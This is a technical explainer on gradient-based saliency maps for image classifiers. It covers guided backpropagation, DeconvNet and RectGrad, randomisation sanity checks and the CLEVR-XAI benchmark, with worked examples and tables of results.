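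### How many units recovery takes

Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the filter size p. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of a thousand filters. In the extreme case of a fully connected network, every filter covers the whole image, so p is the number of pixel values.

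The test image was a photograph of a tabby cat, 224 by 224 pixels. The random convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, moved two pixels at a time, and the random fully connected network had 4,096 hidden units. Of the six maps, three for each network, only guided backpropagation on the convolutional network gave a recognisable cat. Further tests varied the network sizes, with the image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network to save computation. Even with 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a worse guided backpropagation map than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

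We can check these results against the proof. The random deviation of each term in the guided sum is about c²/2 per pixel. Adding up the overlapping patches, the ratio of signal to noise at a typical pixel comes to roughly

√(hidden units ÷ input values) / π,

for both kinds of network, where each pixel has three input values, one per colour.

| Random network | Hidden units | Input values | Signal-to-noise ratio |
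|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 256 filters | 3.0 million | 150,528 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional, 64 filters | 760,000 | 150,528 | 0.7 |
| Fully connected, large image | 4,096 | 150,528 | 0.05 |
| Fully connected, small image | 70,000 | 12,288 | 0.8 |

A ratio of 1.4 means a correlation of about 0.8 with the recovered pattern, which is enough for a recognisable cat, while a ratio of 0.05 looks like static. The last row is harder to reconcile with the images, because it implies that 70,000 units should do about as well as 64 filters. However, the images were compared by eye, and the larger one has twelve times as many pixels, so a viewer can average away more of the noise.

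Nie and colleagues attribute clean guided maps to local connections as well as the sign filter. On this estimate, local connections help because they allow many hidden units with few weights. The convolutional network reuses its 256 filters at nearly 12,000 positions, so it has about 20 hidden units for every input value.

### Faint patches return at full strength

The mean of the gated filters is proportional to y/‖y‖ rather than y. Patches with the values (0.3, 0.4) and (0.03, 0.04) both give (0.6, 0.8), because the forward gate depends only on the sign of wᵢ · y, and dimming a patch doesn't change the sign. A patch of shaded lawn with a tenth of the dog's contrast therefore appears as strongly as the dog in the guided backpropagation map.

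Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt, first author of *When Explanations Lie*, for pointing out an error in an earlier version of their published proof. In the corrected version, they keep the factor 1/‖y‖ until the last step, where they assume that every patch has the same length ‖y‖, ignore the image borders, and obtain a multiple of the image x. Without the equal-length assumption, each pixel is multiplied by the sum of 1/‖y‖ over the patches that contain it.

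Real photographs do not have patches of equal length, so the result is better described as a copy of the image with its local contrast evened out. Evening out the contrast can greatly change the spatial extent. Suppose an object fills a quarter of the image and its pixel values are ten times the background's. In the image itself, 23% of the total magnitude lies outside the object, but in the evened-out copy 75% does, the same as for a uniform map.

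The proof also omits biases, the constants that most networks add before each ReLU. A bias b weakens the effect by shrinking the mean of the gated filters by the factor exp(−b²/(2c²‖y‖²)). This factor is 0.61 if the bias is as large as a filter's typical response to the patch, c‖y‖. With the same bias, it is 0.01 for a patch a third as strong, because the bias alone decides whether the gate is open. So biases that are large compared with the response to faint patches can keep those patches out of the map.

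### Deeper networks and other weights

Adding max-pooling to the random three-layer network made DeconvNet's map recognisable as well. Pooling selects the largest value in a neighbourhood, which is usually positive, so the pooling switches act roughly like the missing forward gate. They are an imperfect substitute because pooling skips some active units and occasionally selects an inactive one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

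For deep networks, they argue that the signals reaching the lowest hidden layer are again approximately independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so the three-layer analysis applies unchanged. On a random VGG-16, the plain gradient map was noise, while guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. Results on ResNet-50 were similar, with some added grid-like texture.

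The independence assumption is doubtful because, after one guided layer, the backward signal already resembles the activations of the layer it has reached, and is therefore related to the gates below it. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, show that this relation helps recovery. They prove that if a layer's filters are orthogonal and of equal length, a signal proportional to the layer's activations gives a map at least as close to the input as a random signal does. They also applied the guided rule to the top few layers of VGG-16 and the plain gradient below, and found that the cosine similarity between map and image rose as they extended the guided rule to more layers.

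Zheng and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that doesn't require normally distributed weights, only weights that favour no direction. It also covers several other rules that remove negative terms during the backward pass, including RectGrad, a later and stricter filter. In their tests, weights drawn from a ring around zero recovered the image as well as normally distributed weights did, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse and distorted the colours.

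### What training removes

Saliency maps are meant for trained networks, so the important question is how much of this still holds after training. The filters of a trained network do not point in all directions. In the first layer, they mostly respond to edges. A patch without edges may therefore fall into what Nie and colleagues call a "dead zone", where it activates no filter. All of its forward gates are then closed, so no signal returns to it. Higher layers similarly discard patches that lack the more complex patterns those layers have learned.

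Nie and colleagues tested this by loading the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a given layer and leaving the layers above random. The guided map lost more of the image with each additional trained convolutional layer, up to the fifth and last convolutional block. Loading trained weights into the fully connected layers above that block made almost no difference.

Then they took the fully trained network and randomised one layer at a time. Randomising the first layer made the map blurry. Randomising the layer at the start of the third block left the map clean but brought back much of the background, while randomising the layer at the start of the fifth block left it clean and without background. So training the convolutional layers does narrow a guided map.

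Zheng and colleagues also found that the guided map resembled the image less in a trained VGG-16 than in one with random weights. For a photograph of a bird, the trained network's map lost the leaves and branches and kept the bird's edges. When they started the backward pass from the activations of a middle layer instead of from the class score, the branches reappeared. They conclude that the background disappears in the higher layers, where it activates no units, and that colour disappears in the lower ones.

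*Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016) showed the narrowing before anyone had explained it. In it, Mahendran and Vedaldi compared backward rules, including one they named DeSaliNet, which treats ReLUs as guided backpropagation does. On AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, DeSaliNet produced crisper pictures than the plain gradient and DeconvNet, suppressing the background and preserving the edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi also used the reversed networks to separate foreground objects from their surroundings. DeSaliNet's pictures alone give little reason to think that the method shows too large a region.

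Guided maps emphasise edges, so they can be compared with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no neural network. Nie and colleagues used a very simple one, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. Its output resembles the guided maps of trained VGG-16, except that it marks every horizontal change in brightness, while the guided maps leave out some patches of background. The guided map of a trained network is thus close to an edge map of what the convolutional layers recognise.

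### The choice of class hardly matters

The map would be a useful explanation if the chosen class depended on those same things. But the narrowing happens in convolutional layers that all classes share. Nie and colleagues credit Mahendran and Vedaldi, among others, with observing earlier that guided maps stay almost the same when a different class is chosen.

Their own explanation for trained networks starts from two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, whose incoming weights had nearly identical histograms. They infer that any two units in the layer also have nearly identical guided maps, so any positive combination of those maps gives the same picture.

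The inference is incomplete, because two lists of independent random numbers also have nearly identical histograms but are uncorrelated. The plain gradients of two such units can likewise be entirely different. The similarity also depends on the sign filter, which makes the two signals more alike at every layer they pass, as in the untrained model of the previous section.

To measure class sensitivity directly, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, picked two random classes for each, and computed the distance between the saliency maps for those classes. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, on both a trained and a random VGG-16. In the trained network, the average was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation.

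The random network's classes have no meaning, so the large distance between its plain gradient maps for two classes is only the distance between two samples of noise. A large distance therefore does not prove that a map locates the evidence for a class. A small distance is more informative, because a map that stays the same for two classes cannot show what distinguishes them.

In a second test, Nie and colleagues made an adversarial example by slightly altering a photograph of a panda so that trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided and DeconvNet maps barely changed. Nie and colleagues take this as further evidence that only the plain gradient is sensitive to class.

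The evidence about guided backpropagation is good, because the network's answer changed completely and the map did not. The plain gradient's map, however, may have changed for some reason other than the new answer. Any small change to the whole image can flip gates, and if the gradient varies a lot between inputs, its map would change even if the network still answered "panda". Testing a random alteration of the same size that left the answer unchanged would have distinguished between these explanations.

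*When Explanations Lie* also found that guided maps don't depend on the parameters in the later layers. Its proof about long products of matrices doesn't strictly cover guided backpropagation, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Guided backpropagation keeps the negative filter weights and removes only negative signals. The convergence measured for guided backpropagation therefore needs a different explanation. Image recovery provides one, and it also explains why the common map looks like the photograph, which convergence to some fixed pattern would not explain by itself.

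### Randomising a trained network

Adebayo and colleagues developed a general test for this kind of insensitivity. If a map explains a network, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. They randomised the weights of trained networks, including Inception v3, starting at the top layer and working down until every layer was random. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

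They first reported that guided backpropagation was completely invariant to randomising the network's weights. In a later correction, they said that the guided map is invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but that randomising the lower layers does distort it. Even so, the map from a fully random network looks much like the input image. They consider their overall findings unchanged.

The corrected result, unlike the original claim, agrees with Nie and colleagues' experiments on partly trained VGG-16 networks, in which training the fully connected layers made almost no difference to the map but training the early convolutional layers changed it greatly. The guided maps of random and trained networks cannot be the same, because a random network's map shows the whole photograph and a trained network's map shows selected parts of it.

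The test still affects the method's reputation. In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey give guided backpropagation as the example of a method that fails these checks because of its modified backward rule.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Several researchers have argued that the tests prove less than they seem to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. Most ImageNet photographs show one centred object, and each MNIST image shows only a handwritten digit. If a random network's map outlines the digit, the map is correct by accident. If the trained network's map outlines it too, the similarity between the maps is not evidence against the method.

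They therefore designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

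In their most relevant experiment, Yona and Greenfeld placed pairs of small photographs side by side. One photograph came from a group of five classes, such as espresso or banana, and the other from a second group, such as baboon or payphone. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. In the example they show, the fine-tuned network's guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from the same network before fine-tuning and from a network with random weights highlighted both photographs.

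So a guided map can leave out a whole object when the network has learned to ignore it. This is good evidence that the map is more than an edge detector, but it doesn't show that the map is sensitive to class. The photographs from the second group never affected the correct label, so the shared layers could learn to stop responding to them, and a dead zone would then remove them from the map for every class. A harder test would train one network to recognise both photographs and compute a guided map for each one's class. The evidence is also limited to example pictures, without a measurement of how much of each map fell on the wrong photograph. And before the further training, the plain gradient marked both photographs too, so the sign filter wasn't the only reason for the wider marking.

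Another concern is that noise can pass the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. But it suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a plain gradient map changes partly because new noise replaces the old, and a low similarity score is weak evidence of what the original map explained. The study also found that the outcome depends on how one randomises the weights.

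Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, point out that these tests can rank methods differently from faithfulness tests, which alter the pixels with the largest values in the map and measure the effect on the prediction. Several modified backward rules do badly on the randomisation tests but well on the faithfulness tests. Binder and colleagues argue that this happens because randomising from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so units with large activations continue to dominate the map.

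Zheng and colleagues tested that explanation on VGG-16 by starting the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% of the positive ones. The two maps differed in the lower layers but were practically the same in the higher layers, so large activations cannot be the reason. They propose that both test results follow from image recovery. A guided map is strong at pixels that feed many active units, and removing those pixels disrupts the prediction whether or not the map is specific to a class.

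They also showed that guided maps are sensitive to some changes in the higher layers. They set most of the weights to zero instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content. The recovery argument predicts this loss because it relies on averaging over many filters, which is still possible with random weights but not when most weights are missing. Guided backpropagation tolerates randomisation especially well compared with other changes.

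In favour of the method, they argue that a guided map shows which information about the image has passed through the network, and should not be read as a score for each pixel. To test this, they fed guided maps back into a trained ResNet-18 as if they were images. The network's response stayed similar for some images and changed a lot for others. Its original predictions were more often correct in the first group. So the maps carry information that bears on the prediction, even if they don't single out the part that favours one class over another.

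### From image recovery to excess breadth

A map can recover the image without being too broad. In the random three-layer network, the score depends on nearly every pixel, and the plain gradient is spread evenly over the whole image. The guided map also covers the image, but hardly any of the pixels it marks have no influence on the score. The map is flawed because its values depend on the contents of each patch and not on how strongly the patch affects the score.

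A small change to the network makes the guided map too broad. Suppose every filter has an identical twin. For patches on the object, the twins' upper weights are drawn independently, but for patches in the background they are opposite, v and −v. The twins then cancel in the background, like the two background units in the four-unit example, so the background has no influence on the score and the plain gradient there is zero. But the sign filter keeps one twin of each background pair. The surviving upper weights have the same positive mean as those on the object, so the guided map shows the background at full strength.

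Trained networks are unlikely to contain such exact twins, and their dead zones remove much of the background before any cancelling is needed. The remaining excess depends on how often the convolutional layers detect something that then gets little or no net weight in the score for the chosen class. This should be rare in a photograph of one centred object on a plain lawn, where the guided map can look well focused, but common in a photograph of a dog beside a cat. The convolutional layers respond to both animals, so a guided map for "dog" is likely to include the cat, even if the cat has no effect on the "dog" score.

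## Training images with a meaningless patch, and the rectified gradient

Convolutional layers respond to many things that have no bearing on the class. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Beomsu Kim and colleagues (2019) covered the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 by 10 square of random pixels, then trained a small network on the altered images. Because the square is identical in every image, it gives no clue to the class. Test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for the same kind of network trained on unaltered images. Kim and colleagues therefore expected the network to have learned to ignore the square, but the plain gradient map still highlighted it.

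Kim and colleagues define noise as any gradient that falls on the background, which includes excess breadth as well as speckle. They attribute this noise to the gates set in the forward pass. A background pixel can have a non-zero derivative only if a path of open gates joins it to the output, and in a trained CIFAR-10 network they found many active units at background positions in every convolutional layer. When irrelevant features pass through these gates, the gradient can return along the same paths. Guided backpropagation uses the same forward gates, so it is exposed to the same problem.

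### What a network learns about a constant patch

Kim and colleagues conclude that the marks on the patch are uninformative, and that this refutes the suggestion in *SmoothGrad* that speckle may faithfully describe the network. But a non-zero derivative means that the score would change if the pixel changed. The network may really have this sensitivity, even though its training never required it.

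A linear model shows how that can happen. Write x for the visible part of the photograph, c for the patch, and let the score be

S = w·x + v·c + b.

The term v·c is the same for every image, so it acts as a second bias. Gradient descent changes v by the error times c, so v only moves along c. The patch has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 values, so v keeps its random starting components in the 299 directions perpendicular to c. The derivatives at the patch are the entries of v, so they look like noise even though they are correct.

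Something similar probably happens in the convolutional network. Its filters are the same at every position, so they respond to edges in the patch as they do to edges elsewhere. The fully connected layers have separate weights for the corner and could suppress its signal, but the patch never varies, so this would not improve any prediction. That is probably why the network doesn't filter out the patch, though Kim and colleagues leave open why it doesn't filter out irrelevant features in general.

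The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a map should show what the score is sensitive to, which includes the patch, or what sets this image apart from others, which does not. DeepLIFT, which measures contributions relative to a reference image, would give the patch exactly zero if the reference contained the same patch.

The accuracy figures can't show that the network ignores the patch either. After the last pooling layer, each unit draws on a region 16 pixels wide, so nearly every unit whose region overlaps the patch also covers some of the photograph, and the patch can influence whether that unit is active. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttributionLab* that designing the data does not determine which features a network uses. They trained a network on synthetic images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy using only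 the objects at the edge. They therefore set the weights by hand as well, in a network that counts pixels of given colours, so that the relevant pixels are known for certain.

### Blanking the background inside the network

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues used a network trained on ordinary photographs. They outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, ten per class, then set the background activations in intermediate layers to zero, a few at a time in random order. They tracked the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, averaging over 50 random orders per image. The average margin stayed positive throughout, so they infer that most images kept their class and that most background activations are irrelevant to the decision.

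This is better evidence than the patch, because the network could have used the backgrounds but evidently did not depend on them. The receptive field of a unit at a background position in a deep layer may include part of the object, so the blanking probably removed some useful information too, which strengthens the result.

But a saliency map explains a score, which can change a lot without changing the predicted class. If blanking the background lowered the margin from 8 to 3, the class would stay the same even though the background had supplied more than half of the margin. Opposite effects can also cancel. If one background region adds 5 to the margin and another subtracts 5, the average over random orders stays flat at every stage, even though the network is highly sensitive to both. The experiment shows that the background is mostly unnecessary for predicting the class, but it doesn't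 show that the gradient there is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also asked why plain gradient maps mark even uniform areas, such as the empty space around a cigarette lighter. They traced the backward signals through Inception V4, a large ImageNet classifier, and found little signal on the background in layers near the output but a great deal in layers near the input. They call this noise accumulation and attribute it to the chain rule, which multiplies the signal at every layer, so that small traces of irrelevant features grow exponentially toward the input.

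This explanation is incomplete, because the chain rule multiplies the object's signals too, and a convolution uses the same filters everywhere. The background's signals can catch up with the object's only if they grow faster, and repeated multiplication does not ensure that. Some of the effect may come from how they drew the signals, which was to average over all channels (the outputs of a layer's different filters). If the averages kept the signs, a thousand channels of random sign would average out to about a thirtieth of their typical size, while averaging the image's three channels would shrink them much less. Noise of constant strength would then look faint near the output and strong at the pixels.

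### The RectGrad rule

Their remedy is the rectified gradient, or RectGrad, which raises the bar for passing a ReLU. Write a for the unit's activation, R for the signal arriving from above, and τ for a threshold. The signal that continues downward is

T = R · 1(a·R > τ).

At the pixels, the method multiplies the arriving signal by the pixel's value and sets negative results to zero.

The product a·R estimates how much the unit contributes to the score. Kim and colleagues justify it with the function a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ at activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose only one unit may pass. The largest activation selects a₁, which adds 3, and the largest gradient selects a₄, which adds nothing because its activation is 0. The largest product by magnitude selects a₃, which lowers the output by 100. The largest signed product selects a₂, which adds 20, more than any other unit.

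With τ = 0, the rectified gradient follows the same rule as guided backpropagation. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a·R is positive exactly when the forward gate is open and the arriving signal is positive. The resulting map is guided backpropagation times the input, with negative values removed. Adding a tiny positive number to every activation opens all the forward gates and gives DeconvNet times the input.

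In practice, Kim and colleagues set τ separately for each layer, as the qth percentile of the products in that layer. The setting q = 0 is not the same as τ = 0, because the lowest product in a layer is normally negative. A small example shows the difference. Take twenty pixels, each read by its own hidden unit ReLU(x), with a score that is a weighted sum of the units:

- Four pixels have the value 1 and weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8.
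- Four have the value 1 and weights of −1, −2, −4 and −8.
- Twelve have the value −1, so their units are off. Half of these units have positive weights and half have negative ones.

The products are −8, −4, −2, −1, twelve zeros, 1, 2, 4 and 8. If τ is the value that q percent of the products do not exceed, RectGrad gives these results:

| q | τ | Units that pass | Pixels marked |
|---|---|---|---|
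| 0 | −8 | 19 | 10 |
| 25 to 80 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 90 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 95 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

At q = 0, the threshold is negative, so products of zero pass it and the signal flows back through units that were off in the forward pass. Six of the ten marked pixels belong to such units and have no influence on the score. In the middle range of q, τ stays at zero because so many units are off. Above q = 80 the map shrinks step by step, although every pixel it loses raises the score. The plain gradient is non-zero at eight pixels at every value of q.

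Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in Inception V4 with photographs of cabbage butterflies. The maps were incomprehensible at q = 0, improved greatly up to q = 20, and hardly changed between 20 and 80, which they also attribute to inactive units. Between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly and flowers or grass. Above 95, they showed mainly the spots on its wings, which Kim and colleagues thought might have influenced the decision most. They used q = 98 for their comparisons with other methods. The case for such a high value is based on how the maps looked, since maps with q up to 80 largely reconstruct the input and sparser maps need a higher q.

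They added two refinements. The first sets the signal to zero along its border before passing it back through a padded convolution, because padding can cause spuriously high activations there. The second makes the maps smoother by changing max-pooling so that the signal is shared among all the units in a neighbourhood in proportion to their activations, instead of going only to the largest.

### How RectGrad compared with other methods

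Kim and colleagues summed the magnitudes each method placed inside the corner on the network trained with the patch. RectGrad with shared pooling placed the least there. Ordinary RectGrad and DeepLIFT placed nearly as little, while the other methods, including guided backpropagation, placed substantial amounts. RectGrad also had the lowest total on the background of the 100 outlined images, and the lowest total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels.

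A nearly empty map would do well on all three tests. To make the comparison fairer, the other methods' finished maps were also thresholded to a similar sparsity, and RectGrad still did better. So filtering at every layer has some effect that trimming the final map doesn't. But none of these tests penalises a map for leaving out part of the object.

Two further tests do penalise missing information. "Remove and retrain" replaces the pixels a method ranks highest with a constant, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. "Keep and retrain" replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead. Kim and colleagues ran both tests at five fractions of the pixels, from 10% to 90%, and trained three networks for each. Lower scores are better in both columns.

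| Ranking of pixels | Remove and retrain | Keep and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Plain gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

When the top pixels are removed, RectGrad's lead is tiny. Multiplying the plain gradient by the input improves its score by 0.016, and RectGrad gains only another 0.002, which could easily be chance with three networks per fraction. Its lead is much larger when the top pixels are kept, so the pixels it ranks highest carry a lot of information about the class. It is unclear how much of this larger lead comes from the threshold, because the comparison omits guided backpropagation times the input, which is RectGrad with τ = 0. A newly trained network may also use pixels that the original one ignored.

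### Does the threshold prevent image recovery?

Guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, and Kim and colleagues argue that RectGrad does not. They note that Nie and colleagues' proof of this recovery assumes normally distributed signals, but a product of activation and gradient is not normally distributed, and RectGrad's threshold varies from layer to layer. This shows only that the proof does not apply to RectGrad, and a later version of the proof by Zheng and colleagues does. RectGrad's last step also multiplies by the pixel values, which puts the photograph directly into the map.

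The experimental evidence comes from adversarial examples. RectGrad's maps often changed a lot, and when they did not, the other methods' maps hardly changed either. But as with the altered panda, the maps may have changed only because the image did. With a cutoff at the 98th percentile, a slight change in activations can push some units above the cutoff and others below it.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Leon Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the image fixed and explaining a different class. They tested RectGrad at the recommended q = 98 on 200 images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network. Its maps, like those of several other methods, stayed almost identical when the class changed or when random weights replaced those of the later layers. When they started the backward pass from two different sets of random numbers, the signals reached a cosine similarity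 of at least 0.99 as they moved back through the layers. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation rule that did not converge in this way, and it had also done well on the patch.

This is stronger evidence about class sensitivity than the adversarial examples. However, Sixt and colleagues describe RectGrad as removing the lowest q percent of the gradient, whereas the original rule uses activation times gradient. If their code matches their description, they tested a slightly different rule. The original rule would probably still be somewhat insensitive to class, because a unit with a very large activation can exceed the threshold for many classes.

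### A black square that the map leaves out

Independent users found that RectGrad can also leave out relevant features. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, applied it to a network that compresses photographs of faces into 400 numbers. Averaging these numbers over faces with an attribute such as a hat, and subtracting the average over faces without it, gives a direction that represents the attribute. They used RectGrad to map which pixels affected how strongly a face's numbers pointed in that direction. The maps were cleaner than those from guided backpropagation, but they did not highlight dark glasses. When Brocki and Chung pasted blue and black squares into the photographs, the network's numbers clearly encoded both, but the map highlighted the blue square and only parts of the black square's edges.

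Brocki and Chung (2020) traced the cause a year later in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*. They added a black square to a random half of 4,000 photographs, and a network with three convolutional layers learned to tell which photographs had the square with 99.8% accuracy. Only the square was related to the answer, yet every RectGrad value inside it was exactly zero.

The cause is the final multiplication by the pixel values, since a black pixel has the value 0. Rescaling the pixels to run from −0.5 to 0.5 does not solve the problem, because middle grey then becomes zero. Brocki and Chung found that RectGrad with this scaling suppressed the plumage of great grey owls. Leaving out the multiplication restored both the square and the plumage in the saliency maps.

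A method that judges importance by contribution times pixel value gives zero at a black pixel however much the network depends on it, so it can miss the whole relevant region. The sums that Kim and colleagues used to measure background noise would not reveal this. The objection that a network may not use the features its designers intended also applies here, because this network could have recognised the square by its edges or corners alone.

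### Does a threshold find the right extent?

Even without the multiplication, the threshold removes signals because they are small, whereas guided backpropagation produces false marks because its sign filter removes the signals that would have cancelled them. The threshold can therefore remove a small genuine signal and keep a large one that should have been cancelled.

In the hand-worked network with an object pixel o, a background pixel b and an opposing detail p, RectGrad's threshold can remove a false mark, or keep it and remove the object. The four hidden units have products of 3, 1, −1 and −2, and the two units connected to b cancel. Guided backpropagation gives (3, 1, 0), with a false mark on b. RectGrad with τ = 1 removes that mark and gives (3, 0, 0). If the weights of the two background units change from 1 and −1 to 4 and −4, they still cancel, so the plain gradient is still (3,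 0, −2). But the products become 3, 4, −4 and −2, and RectGrad with τ = 3 gives (0, 4, 0), which omits the object and keeps a background pixel that has no influence on the score.

The percentile also limits how many units can pass. At q = 98, at most about 2% of the units in a layer pass, whether the network relies on a spot on a wing or on an entire landscape. This limits the map's extent for reasons unrelated to the image, although the exact number of marked pixels also depends on how much the filters of the surviving units overlap. In the butterfly maps, which use the same network and photograph, the relevant region seems to include the flowers at q = 85 but seems to be only a few spots at q = 98.

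A better test of spatial extent would hold q fixed and vary the size of a region known to drive the score. If RectGrad finds the right extent, the area it marks should grow and shrink with that region.

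## Synthetic images where the relevant object is known

Testing whether a map has the right extent requires images in which the relevant region is known and varies in size. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built such a benchmark in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They compared ten methods, including the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, but not RectGrad.

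Arras and colleagues used images that follow the design of CLEVR, a collection for testing whether networks can answer questions about pictures. Each image is a computer rendering of three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface. The solids differ in shape, size, colour and material, and often stand close together or partly hide one another. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" has one relevant object. A program generates both the scene and the question, so the researchers could look up that object and mark its pixels. They did this for 39,761 questions about 10,000 images. In the 128-by-128-pixel images the network receives, the relevant object covers 428 pixels on average, or 2.6% of the image, with a range of 40 to 2,040 pixels. They also marked the pixels of all the objects in each scene, which together cover 16% of the image on average.

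They also wrote 100,000 harder questions, which involve counting, comparing or locating objects and have no single correct mask. CLEVR stores each question as a chain of steps, for example "find the grey cube, find the objects to its left, count them". The narrowest mask contains only the objects that some step identifies as unique, and the widest contains every object that any step returns. The ranking of the methods hardly depended on the choice of mask.

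This design avoids two problems with photographs. The grey surface carries no information about the answer, whereas a photograph's background may. The relevant object also changes with the question, so a map cannot score well just by outlining everything in the image. The network passes the image through four convolutional layers, then combines the result with the question in fully connected layers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the comparison used only those correct answers.

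### Ranking the right pixels and placing the total

The benchmark scores each map in two ways. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest values that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Mass accuracy is the share of the sum of the map's values that falls inside the mask, so one minus the mass accuracy is the share outside a known object.

The two scores can differ greatly. For example, suppose an object covers four pixels of a 100-pixel image. In map A, the object pixels have value 10 and all others have value 1. In map B, one object pixel has value 10, three background pixels have value 1, and the rest are zero.

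| | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 100% | 29% | 81% |
| Map B | 25% | 77% | 97% |

The object's four pixels are the brightest in Map A, but 71% of the map's total lies outside the object because the 96 faint pixels add up to more than the four bright ones. Map B has most of its total inside the object but highlights only one of the object's four pixels.

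The last column matters because Arras and colleagues computed mass accuracy on squared values. They tried ten ways of reducing three colour channels to one value per pixel and reported the best one for each method. Squaring gave the highest mass accuracy. For the plain gradient they squared twice, which would raise map A to 99.8%. The published mass scores therefore give little weight to faint values spread over the background. The shares outside the object would probably be larger if measured on plain magnitudes.

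### What the methods scored

The mass accuracy for all objects minus the mass accuracy for the target is the share of the relevance that fell on the wrong objects. The relevance outside the objects fell on the grey surface.

| Method | Rank accuracy | Total on target | Total on other objects | Total on background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
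| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradient | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| DeconvNet | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, explained below.

Guided backpropagation placed 42% of its total outside the target, less than the plain gradient's 51%, even though the extra squaring favoured the plain gradient. The sign filter therefore can't be the main reason that guided maps extend onto the background here. As with the constant patch in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the output may actually be sensitive to the grey surface, which hardly varies between images.

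The ranking changes for targets of more than 1,000 pixels. The plain gradient had a mass accuracy of 0.82 and guided backpropagation 0.76, but guided backpropagation kept the better rank accuracy, 0.63 against 0.55. This resembles the difference between maps B and A. The plain gradient has a few very strong pixels on the object, while guided backpropagation covers more of the object but has more of its total outside it. The double squaring may explain the plain gradient's lead in mass accuracy, because it favors maps with a few strong pixels.

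In guided backpropagation, applying the sign filter at every ReLU gave scores about 0.10 higher than applying it only in the convolutional layers. The convolutional-only version's mass accuracy is thus close to the plain gradient's. DeconvNet did worse when its rule covered the whole network, scoring near zero.

The fully connected layers probably matter because the question enters the network there. The forward gates in the convolutional layers are the same for every question about an image, but those in the fully connected layers depend on the question. A backward signal that passes through these question-dependent gates can favour the cyan sphere over the red cube. DeconvNet does not use the forward gates, so it loses this information.

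Adebayo and colleagues had earlier found that guided maps hardly change when a network's higher layers are randomised, and Arras and colleagues regard their own results as contradicting this. Both findings can be true, because a guided map could highlight the right sphere and still look the same for the answers "metal" and "rubber". The benchmark varies the question and always explains the answer that the network gave. It doesn't compare maps for different answers to the same image and question, which would be the equivalent of testing class sensitivity.

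The masks also leave out shadows, which could help the network recognise a shape. Guided backpropagation's mass accuracy rises from 0.58 to 0.64 for questions about colour, where shadows should not help, so they explain at most a small part of the saliency outside the masks. Other objects may also matter to the answer. If a second small sphere turned cyan, the question would become ambiguous and the network's score might change. A derivative there could be correct even though the mask counts it as an error.

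### How LRP shares out the score

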